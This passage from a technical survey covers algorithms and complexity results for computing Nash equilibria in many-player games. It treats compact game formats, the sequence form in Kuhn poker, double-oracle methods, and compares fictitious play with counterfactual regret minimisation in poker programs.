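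Later proofs extended the result to ordinary ε-equilibria. Chen, Cheng and Tang obtained a bound of 2^(cn/log n) in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2015). Rubinstein raised it to 2^(cn) in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, and his bound holds even if a small constant fraction of the players may play badly. For two players, *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) credits Fearnley and Savani with a proof that a deterministic program must read a constant fraction of the table's cells.

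### Games with a short description

These bounds concern games whose payoffs follow no pattern. Babichenko points out that they cannot hold for games with a short description, because Goldberg and Roth found a method whose number of queries is polynomial in the length of the description. Their method still needs a long computation.

In an In/Out game with 18 players, the payoff from entering might depend only on how many players enter. Eighteen numbers then describe the game, whereas its payoff table has 4.7 million entries. Several standard formats use patterns like this, and the table gives their sizes for ten players with ten strategies each.

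| Format | What a player's payoff depends on | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | Everybody's strategy | 10¹¹ |
| Graphical game | The player's own strategy and those of three neighbours | 100,000 |
| Polymatrix game | A sum of two-player games with each of the others | 9,000 |
| Action-graph game | The player's own action and how many players choose it | 100 |

The last row is the simplest kind of action-graph game. An action-graph game has a graph whose nodes are actions, and the payoff from an action depends on how many players choose each neighbouring action.

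These formats lose no information if the game has the pattern. They also speed up payoff calculations. In the 18-player game, a program can find the probability of each number of entrants by adding the 17 rivals one at a time, which takes a few hundred multiplications. Using the table would mean summing over 131,072 combinations of the rivals' choices.

A Nash equilibrium can be hard to find even in a game with a short description, as the hardness results for polymatrix games show. Correlated equilibria are easier to find in such games too. Babichenko cites a method by Jiang and Leyton-Brown that computes an exact one in polynomial time for many compact games.

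### The sequence form

A poker payoff depends on every player's actions, so the formats above do not help much. But poker players move in order, and the sequence form uses this order to replace complete plans with sequences. A sequence is the list of moves that one player makes on the way to some point in the game tree.

In two-player Kuhn poker, player 1 has four sequences for each of the three cards: check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. With the empty sequence, that makes 13. Player 2 also has 13. A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

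The unknowns are the probabilities that a player makes all the moves in a sequence, provided that the cards and the opponent allow it. For player 1 with a Queen they satisfy

x(check) + x(bet) = 1,
x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

A player who checks a Queen with probability 0.8 and then calls a bet with probability 0.25 has x(check) = 0.8 and x(check, call) = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.8 gives back the probability of calling.

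Each ending of the game adds one term to the expected payoff, equal to the payoff at that ending times the probability of the deal, one of player 1's unknowns and one of player 2's. The payoff matrix therefore has 13 rows and 13 columns, with 30 nonzero entries, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's unknowns when the other's are fixed. The constraints are also linear, so the two-player theory carries over. A zero-sum game becomes a linear program and a general-sum game becomes a linear complementarity problem, both proportional in size to the tree. Von Stengel notes that Romanovskii published the zero-sum result in 1962, but that English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades.

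The Lemke–Howson algorithm does not work on the sequence form, because its first step drops the label of one pure strategy, and a pure strategy usually involves several sequences. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel instead used Lemke's more general algorithm, which adds a variable, z₀. In a later version, the players begin at any chosen pair of strategies, and z₀ is the weight they still give to that pair. It starts at 1 and can rise as well as fall along the way, and the algorithm stops when it reaches zero.

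The method finds an exact equilibrium, as Lemke–Howson does, but it can still take exponentially many pivots. It also requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own moves or anything they have learned.

With three players, the sequence form stays small, but its equations again contain products of unknowns. Three-player Kuhn poker has 33 sequences per player. Ganzfried wrote the game with 249 unknowns (99 sequence probabilities, 99 shortfalls and 51 multipliers), and complete solvers for many-player games can now solve it.

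Real poker is too large even for this format. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) reports that linear programming had solved games with 10⁸ states, while two-player limit Texas hold'em has 10¹⁸ and the three-player version has 10²⁴.

### Growing a small table

Another approach keeps the table but fills in only the part the algorithm needs. In 1972, Robert Wilson ran Lemke–Howson on a game tree and stored only the pure strategies that the players were currently using. To check whether another strategy was better, a subroutine searched the tree for a best response.

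The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, works in rounds:

1. Start with a table of one or a few strategies per player and compute an equilibrium of it.
2. For each player, find a best response among all the strategies of the full game.
3. If no best response improves on the current payoffs, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the table and repeat.

In the three-row game used as the worked example for support enumeration, suppose the table starts with row 2 and Right. Player 1's best response to Right is row 3, so the method adds row 3, and the equilibrium of this larger table is row 3 against Right. Player 2's best response to row 3 is Left, so the method adds Left. The only equilibrium of rows 2 and 3 against both columns is ((0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3)), in which player 1 gets 4. Row 1 would give player 1 only 3, so the method stops with an equilibrium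 of the full game without ever adding row 1.

The result is exact if the program solves each small table exactly and finds true best responses. How small the table stays depends on the equilibrium. In the number-matching game, the only equilibrium uses every number, so the table must grow to full size. With three or more players, the program needs a many-player solver for the small table, which also grows exponentially with the number of players.

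### Learning by repeated play

For the largest games, only methods based on repeated self-play are practical. One of them is fictitious play, in which a player's average strategy after round t is (1 − 1/t) times the old average plus 1/t times a best response to the other players' averages. A program can find the best response by going through the player's information sets one at a time, so in the poker tournament Ganzfried and Sandholm needed 169, 338 and 507 calculations for the three players and never listed a pure strategy.

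The other standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which builds on regret matching. The regret for a pure strategy is the total extra payoff a player would have received by using it in every past round. In the next round, the player chooses among the strategies with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

In the three-player In/Out game, suppose each player starts by entering with probability 1/2. Entering would pay 0.5 and the mixture earns 0.25, so In has a regret of 0.25 and Out has −0.25. Everybody therefore enters in round 2, and each gets −1. The regret for Out rises by 1 to 0.75 while the regret for In stays at 0.25, so each player enters with probability 0.25 in round 3. The next three probabilities are 0.63, 0.71 and 0.707, and the last is the symmetric equilibrium to three digits.

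If player 3 starts at 0.4 instead, the small difference grows. By round 10, players 1 and 2 enter for certain and player 3 stays out.

CFR applies regret matching separately at every information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players' actions would lead there if the player tried to reach it. A program stores a few numbers per information set, so its memory use grows with the number of information sets rather than the number of game states.

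### Why the guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, both methods approach an equilibrium. To see this for regret, suppose that neither player's average regret per round exceeds ε, and let V be player 1's average payoff. Then no strategy earns player 1 more than V + ε against player 2's average strategy. Because player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's, player 1's average strategy earns at least V − ε against any strategy of player 2. So when both players use their average strategies, player 1 gets at least V − ε and can gain at most 2ε by deviating. The same holds for player 2.

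In a general-sum game, player 2's regret bounds only player 2's own payoff and gives no lower bound on player 1's. The average strategies may also give payoffs different from those the players earned while adjusting to each other. With three players, another step fails because the average of the product of two rivals' probabilities need not equal the product of their averages. Low regret then guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

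Regret minimisation keeps one guarantee in larger games. Gibson proved that it eventually stops using strictly dominated strategies, including those that become dominated once others are removed. This helps in small games such as two-player Kuhn poker, where many actions are dominated, but Ganzfried (2020) argues in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that only a very small fraction of actions in Texas hold'em are dominated.

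No learning rule can be fast on every game with many players. Babichenko uses his query bound to show that a wide class of adjustment rules needs exponentially many rounds to reach an approximate equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves a related bound for players who each know only their own payoffs. Whatever protocol they use, the amount of information they must exchange is exponential in the number of players, even if a small fraction of them may play any strategy.

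### The record with three or more players

Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million rounds on two small three-player games and measured what each player could gain by deviating. In Kuhn poker, the largest gain was 0.0045 antes per hand. In Leduc hold'em, which adds a second betting round and a shared card, the gains were between 0.11 and 0.13 antes. CFR came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker but not in Leduc hold'em.

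They nevertheless used CFR for three-player limit hold'em. To fit the game into memory, they grouped hands into classes. One program had only two classes per betting round, so it could only distinguish above-average hands from below-average ones. Another had 16 classes but did not keep the classes from earlier rounds. The 16-class program won the three-player events of the 2009 computer poker competition, and a variant of it came second. Beating the other entrants does not show that the strategies were near an equilibrium, and nobody could check whether they were.

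Fictitious play came closer to an equilibrium in the tournament study. Ganzfried and Sandholm solved the game for 946 combinations of chip counts, recalculated the value of each combination from the results and repeated the process 21 times. With the final strategies, no player could gain more than $0.0488 from a $100 prize pool by switching to another strategy of betting everything or folding.

Ganzfried compared the two methods on payoff tables with random entries between 0 and 1, usually running each for 10,000 rounds. The last two columns show the average gain still available to the player with the most to gain.

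| Players | Strategies per player | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 2, general-sum | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.064 | 0.043 |

The five-player games in the last row ran for only 1,000 rounds. CFR was better in two of the three zero-sum settings. In the other twelve settings, fictitious play was better in ten and tied in two. Fictitious play was also better on six of nine families of five-player games from GAMUT and tied on the other three. The differences were often tiny, and the largest table had only 500,000 payoffs. The tests involved no hidden information and used the basic form of each method, so they do not show which one suits a large poker game. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm combined a form of CFR with search during play, and their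 program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

A program that has found an exact equilibrium must still choose which of many equilibria to play. Szafron and colleagues found a family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker in which player 2 always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. By bluffing more often with weak cards, player 2 can move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 without leaving the family. But if player 2 bluffs according to one equilibrium while player 3 plays according to another, player 2's loss can rise to 1/32 of a chip per hand.

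Ganzfried and colleagues' Kuhn poker program used the family's safest strategies and won 0.035 chips per hand over about 8.1 million hands, compared with 0.031 for the best of the ten student programs. The student programs used neural networks, CFR, models of their opponents and hand-written rules. The worst lost 956,000 chips, so the win rates partly reflect how much each program took from weak players.

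In 2025 Ganzfried recommended exact solvers for small many-player games with hidden information and the logit path for medium-sized ones. For very large games he saw no option but CFR or fictitious play. He added that a program can easily measure how far the resulting strategies are from an equilibrium, which is true when it can search the whole game for best responses, as in Kuhn poker. For three-player hold'em, Abou Risk and Szafron found this measurement infeasible even with grouped hands, because one run of CFR took months and the check needed a run for each player.
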